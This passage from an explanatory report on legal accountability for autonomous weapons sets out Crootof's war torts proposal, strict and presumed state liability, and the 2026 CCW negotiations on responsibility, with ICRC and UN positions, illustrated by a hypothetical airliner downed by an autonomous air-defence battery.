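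Crootof borrows from tort law, the national law under which people pay for injuries they cause, whether or not they committed a crime. A "war tort" is a serious violation of IHL that gives rise to state responsibility. The same attack can be both a war crime and a war tort, and the proposal would still allow the prosecution of anyone who acted intentionally or recklessly.

Crootof wants the state to pay because it chooses, buys and deploys the weapons, can demand safer designs, and has enough money to compensate victims. For autonomous weapons, liability would be strict, meaning that the state would pay whether or not anyone was at fault. One reason is that it would be nearly impossible to prove which designer, programmer or officer failed to take care. Another is that using these weapons is dangerous even when everyone is careful.

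National law often applies strict liability to such activities, because it affects how often people engage in them as well as how carefully. If the state in the airliner case were liable only for negligence, it could test the battery, train the crew and check the flight plans, and then owe nothing for any accidents that still happened. It would have no financial reason to consider whether the battery should be running beside a civil air route at all. Under strict liability it would also pay for accidents that happened despite reasonable care, so it might switch the battery off when bombers were unlikely. It would pay if the battery were hacked, too, even if its security precautions had been reasonable. Its only defence would be to prove that the victims knowingly took an unreasonable risk, which passengers on a scheduled flight would hardly have done.

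Crootof suggests that states could agree to this in a protocol to a broader treaty on autonomous weapons. They could set up a special tribunal, pass national laws allowing claims, and waive their immunity. Governments may abandon their citizens' claims and families may lack the means to sue, so independent "International Representative Plaintiffs" would bring cases for them, much as public prosecutors do in criminal law.

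Crootof's proposal is ambiguous about reasonable mistakes. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a war tort is still a *violation* of IHL. If a reasonable mistake violates nothing, version (d) is not a war tort on a literal reading, and the state owes nothing. Crootof clearly means to include such cases, since the article's opening examples include the downing of a passenger jet with no one acting intentionally or recklessly. But including them requires treating the weapon's act as a violation regardless of what any human reasonably believed, and Geiss considers that point unsettled.

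### From one kind of weapon to all civilian harm

In a second article titled *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) removes the ambiguity by dropping the requirement of a violation. States would pay for acts in armed conflict that harm civilians, whether or not the acts are lawful and whatever weapon is used. Relatives of civilians killed as lawful "collateral damage" by a piloted bomber would have a claim, just like the family of a passenger killed by an autonomous battery. The 2016 article left this extension for later work and credited Michael Reisman with a similar idea from the 1990s.

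This changes the argument as well as the scope. The 2016 case for strict liability depended on autonomous weapons being unusually unpredictable, while the later case depends on who bears the harm of war. Crootof (2024), in *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, writes that soldiers presumably understand and accept the risk of accidents, while civilians do not. For Crootof, the "actual accountability gap" is that harmed civilians go without redress, whether the harm was a crime, an accident or an expected side effect of a lawful attack. Convicting someone does not close this gap. In the *Al Mahdi* case, the International Criminal Court ordered payments to individual victims, but the convicted man had no money, so a largely volunteer-funded trust fund had to cover the damages.

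In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) sets out the choices a working system would require, including who may claim, what level of harm counts and which defences to allow, but is reluctant to recommend one design. One possibility follows the US compensation fund for the 11 September 2001 attacks. Victims would choose between a quick payment from a claims commission and a slower suit that might establish what happened. Another is to build on the claims commission that Ukraine and other states were exploring in 2022 for damage done by Russia. Crootof wants a permanent body instead, because special commissions tend to serve victims whose cause is popular.

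Under the 2022 version of the proposal, the state would pay the families in all four versions of the airliner case. Paying would not affect whether the commander could be prosecuted or disciplined. In version (d), the payment would be the families' only legal remedy, and it would come without any finding that anyone did wrong.

### Other ways of extending liability

Geiss reaches a similar result with fewer new legal mechanisms, arguing that a state that gains a military advantage from a technology nobody fully understands should bear the risk. The state could be held to strict liability or to "presumed liability", which reverses the burden of proof. In version (d), a state under presumed liability could avoid paying by opening its files and showing that it had taken proper care, but under strict liability it would have to pay even then.

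Geiss cites the Space Liability Convention of 1972 as a precedent. It makes a state that launches a satellite liable without fault if the satellite causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. An airliner destroyed by a falling satellite would therefore be covered, while one destroyed by a careful army's missile probably would not. The treaty shows that states can accept strict liability towards each other for a dangerous technology. But autonomous weapons, unlike satellites, are designed to cause damage, and Geiss concedes that applying such a rule to them in war needs more thought.

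Geiss would also define more precisely what care a state must take before it deploys a weapon. Precautions could include automatic shut-off, live monitoring and cautious programming ("shoot second"), with stricter duties in a crowded city than in an empty area. This would help in version (c) by turning vague carelessness into a specific breach, but not in version (d), where the state had taken the precautions.

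Other lawyers prefer to extend criminal liability. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, reject strict liability and ask judges to recognise AI systems as "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". If courts agreed, the AI system would count as the subordinate that command responsibility requires and version (c) lacks, and a commander who should have known could be liable. Crootof calls stretching command responsibility to cover negligence "misguided", for the reasons given in 2016. She also considers it insufficient, because many civilian deaths involve no negligence.

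### Is payment a substitute for blame?

The moral objection to war torts is that a state could treat compensation as the price of killing people. Crootof accepts that tort law puts a price on conduct while criminal law prohibits it, so she would keep deliberate and reckless killing within criminal law. States now usually pay nothing for other civilian deaths, so requiring compensation would make killing civilians more expensive.

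The price might still be too low to change what a state does. Suppose that running the battery for a month carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying an airliner even when everyone is careful, and that the state would then owe $60 million. The expected cost is $6,000 a month, which is too little to make an air force move the battery, though the payment would help the families.

At present, the victims bear most of the cost of these accidents. If the state had to pay, taxpayers would bear it instead, although most of them had no say in the attack. It is fairer for the public whose government bought the weapon to pay than for the victims to, at least where voters can remove that government. Crootof notes that American military contractors are indemnified against product liability, so the companies that make defective systems also escape much of the cost. A state that had to pay for accidents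 would have a reason to negotiate different contracts.

Human Rights Watch's worry about deterrence is harder to answer. An officer who knows that the treasury will pay has no personal reason to be careful. Crootof replies that the main causes of accidents are institutional. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the incidents that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to prevent such errors and hired about 166 people for it, but the Trump administration later scrapped it. In March 2026 what appears to have been an American strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 175 people. Crootof argues that a legal duty to pay would give the military an incentive that careless leaders could not remove so easily.

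That is plausible but untested, and the record of voluntary payments is not encouraging. The United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and spring 2007. Yet the journalist Azmat Khan, whom Crootof quotes, found that the same intelligence and surveillance failures happened "again and again" in American operations in the region. A compulsory scheme with larger awards and public findings might work better, but it would still do little to deter an individual officer unless the military also used its disciplinary powers.

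The greatest practical difficulty is getting states to consent. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. Crootof predicted in 2016 that autonomous weapons would be different, because the public would demand that someone answer for a disaster, and states would prefer a duty to pay over an expansion of criminal law. Scharf and Bazzy's proposal is the kind of expansion Crootof feared, but it comes from scholars, and there is little sign yet that governments feel threatened by it.

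The fact that states sometimes pay voluntarily is also weaker evidence that they would consent to a treaty than Crootof suggests. An *ex gratia* payment lets the government decide whom to pay, how much and when, and doesn't commit it to paying in later cases. A war torts treaty would take that discretion away, and the 2022 version would do so for every civilian harmed in every war. States are therefore more likely to accept the narrower 2016 proposal, though it would not help most civilian victims. Crootof admitted in April 2026 that calling for more accountability at that moment "feels like shouting into the wind".

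## What governments, the Red Cross and UN bodies have accepted

War torts would need the consent of governments, which have so far agreed to much less. In 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first decided to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Since then they have accepted that people and states, never machines, must answer for what the weapons do. They have not agreed on any new crime or any duty to compensate victims.

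### From the guiding principles to the 2026 report

In 2019 the GGE adopted eleven guiding principles, two of which concern accountability. One holds that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. The other requires states to ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, in accordance with existing international law. The principles add nothing to that law, so they don't help in version (d) of the airliner case, where the mistake is blameless.

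The principles did not mention the responsibility of states as such. The GGE on LAWS later addressed it in its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), affirming that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that involve these weapons. This created no new obligation, because it applies the first of the International Law Commission's articles to a new technology.

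From 2024 the group worked on a draft known as the rolling text, which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Box V of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covered responsibility and accountability in five paragraphs. The chair circulated another revision on 3 September 2026, the day before adoption, and delegates went through it that afternoon. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains a transcript of the session.

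| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Draft of 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | States, parties to a conflict and individuals, for their decisions about the weapons | The same three, for their decisions about the *use* of the weapons |
| Individual accountability | States "must ensure" it, including through a responsible chain of human command | Paragraph kept; no delegation objected |
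| Practical measures | States "should" provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training | "Should" kept, against Russian and Indian objections |
| Violations | States "must" take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress them | States "must" take the necessary measures; delegates disputed how far the duty reaches |
| Incidents | States "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigation, reporting and appropriate action | States "must" have effective internal mechanisms; investigation, reporting and action removed |
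| Compensation for victims | Nothing | Nothing |

The group kept negotiating until the evening of 4 September, so some of this wording may have changed again before the group adopted its report by consensus. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The following week, in den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory meeting and said that it included measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had gone and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

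### What happened to the duty to investigate

The general principle was never at risk of being rejected, but delegates disagreed about what it meant. When Russia asked for the sentence about states and individuals to include both "responsible" and "accountable", the American delegate wanted time to think. He said some states treat the two words as synonyms, while others use "accountable" only for punishing people who have broken a rule. The difference matters in version (c), where the commander is careless, because the state is probably responsible but there may be no one to hold accountable in the narrower sense.

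Limiting the sentence to decisions about *use* could also matter. Box V covered decisions about the weapons generally and added that states should consider responsibility across the weapon's life cycle. The narrower wording applies more clearly to a battery commander who uses the weapon than to an engineer who finished working on it years before the war.

The paragraph on incidents was cut the most. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, In den Bosch explained that it now contained only what was essential, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The British delegate pointed out that the sentence no longer included the mechanisms' purpose. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "need to", since it reserved "must" for existing legal obligations and did not think this was one. Britain and South Korea agreed. Russia preferred "are encouraged to",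 Panama wanted to keep "must", and the chair moved on without settling the wording.

Some states had wanted firmer text. In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Ukraine argued that the duties to suppress violations and to have effective means of investigating them are customary law and not purely a state's internal affair. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", which might have left room for outside investigators. Mozambique said that greater autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility or accountability, but none of the three states asked for compensation.

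Ukraine's position is strong where someone suspects a war crime, because states already have a duty to prosecute grave breaches. The American position is more plausible for an apparent accident, but the December wording would also have added most in those cases. It covered incidents that "may involve violations", and after an airliner goes down nobody can tell version (c) from version (d) without examining the files. The state would have had to investigate, though it could have used its own investigators and kept their findings private.

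States also disagreed about evidence. One subparagraph of the September draft required that people be able to understand the weapons. It used the terms "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable", but no longer "explainable". The United States and Israel asked to delete the subparagraph. Pakistan objected that it could not see how states would ensure accountability without traceability. Britain had noted the day before that engineers use "traceable" to mean the ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output, not the ability to trace a weapon back to the person who decided to use it. Records of that data and logic would still help an inquiry into the airliner, since they could show whether test results had predicted that kind of error.

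In den Bosch also removed a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Germany, Brazil, Cuba and others regretted the deletion. The paragraph was one of the few provisions that dealt with how a government chooses its weapons, the stage where Crootof locates much of the state's responsibility.

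### How much the text binds anyone

The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, a meeting of all the parties held every few years, endorse the agreed elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Although the report is not a treaty, a consensus text like this can still influence the law, because lawyers may cite it as evidence of what states believe their obligations are.

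Türkiye tried to prevent that shortly before adoption. Its delegate stated on record in a United Nations session that "must" in the text only reflects existing obligations, and applies to each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it added that joining the consensus did not mean accepting these formulations as customary law. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. One government's statement doesn't settle how others must read the text, but it makes it harder to argue that all 128 parties accepted a new duty.

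Russia told the preparatory meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. It thinks states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. The United States has also argued that existing law is enough. In September, however, it said the chair's draft was a robust enough basis for further discussion, and it concentrated on legal accuracy.

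Anyone who calls existing law sufficient has to accept that the families in version (d) may receive nothing unless the state chooses to pay.

### The Red Cross looks to the weapon

The ICRC agrees that legal duties fall on people and states, not on machines. In views it gave the CCW parties in 2016, it said a state could be liable for violations by a weapon it had not adequately tested or reviewed. A programmer who deliberately made a weapon violate IHL would be criminally liable, and so would a commander who activated one that could not comply. In other cases, the weapon's unpredictability might mean that nobody had the knowledge or intent a conviction requires. The ICRC therefore recognises the gap that Human Rights Watch describes, but it has not made new crimes or compensation its main demand.

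The ICRC's remedy is to restrict the weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) lists the parts of the draft that states had to keep. They include the ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, the rules on human judgement and control, and the requirements for testing. The accountability paragraphs are not on the list. This makes sense if accountability depends on control, because a court can fairly judge a commander who can foresee what a weapon will do.

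The ICRC considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty but wanted two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The ICRC had found it hard, in its December 2025 position paper, to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations against wounded or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

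The second would have limited autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Other objects become targets only because of how someone is using them, and that can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. The December 2025 draft contained a weaker restriction to "military objects", which was later removed.

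Neither addition would prohibit the air-defence battery, because it targets aircraft and a bomber is military by nature. Under the rule on anticipating effects, however, using the system beside a civil air route in version (b) would arguably be unlawful from the moment the commander switched it on, because she knew of the risk. Version (c) is similar, at least for the state, since the test results were in its own files. In version (d), the testing had given no warning, so the ICRC's rules would not change the families' position.

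### UN human rights bodies and the Secretary-General

The UN's human rights experts took up the question before the CCW did, and considered a wider range of remedies. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the Human Rights Council on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. He examined whether programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the soldiers who deploy the weapon or political leaders could be held responsible. If none of them was suitable, he warned, the resulting vacuum would let the weapons' users act with impunity. He thought a weapon that made responsibility impossible should count as unlawful.

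Heyns discussed making manufacturers strictly liable, as product liability law does, but doubted that it was fair to expect victims to sue in a foreign country, often without money. He then suggested several other possibilities:

- States could assign responsibility to a named person before using the weapon.
- The weapon could carry recording devices, with a compulsory review after every lethal use, whoever had died.
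- Several people could share responsibility.
- Lawmakers could amend the rules of command responsibility.
- The law could put more emphasis on the state than on individuals.

The compulsory review would have gone further than the incident clause that states trimmed in 2026, because it would have applied even when no one suspected a violation. Naming a responsible person in advance would give the relatives in version (d) someone who had to explain the deaths. It would not make that person guilty, and a court that convicted them for having been named would be punishing them for an accident. Heyns wanted governments to suspend the development and use of these weapons until they agreed on a framework.

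In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless they had established that doing so complied with the right to life. It also said that states must investigate suspected violations of that right in armed conflict. The duty to investigate therefore has a basis outside the CCW, although the committee's interpretations are not binding and the United States disputes that the covenant covers its conduct abroad. In resolution 51/22, adopted in 2022, the UN Human Rights Council commissioned a study of new military technologies and human rights. The UN General Assembly cites that resolution in its resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons.

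The main UN standard on remedies for victims, the General Assembly's 2005 principles on remedy and reparation, is not specific to autonomous weapons. It recognises a right to prompt and adequate reparation for victims of gross human rights violations and serious violations of IHL. It also encourages states to set up national programmes for victims when those who are liable cannot or will not pay. Because the right depends on a violation, it helps the families in version (c) much more than those in version (d).

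UN Secretary-General António Guterres gathered governments' views in a 2024 report that, according to the summary reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), ended with his own conclusions. He called for a binding instrument by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with IHL, and regulate the rest. In a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, he and the president of the ICRC described the coming Review Conference as "the clearest path available" to negotiating such an instrument.

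### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, but did not succeed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" a possible instrument, without committing to make it binding.

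*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most states favoured a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States for the weaker language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively.

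The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so the states that resisted a duty to investigate incidents could also block a duty to pay for them. Governments that want either duty could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A new treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States and Russia have joined neither of the earlier two.
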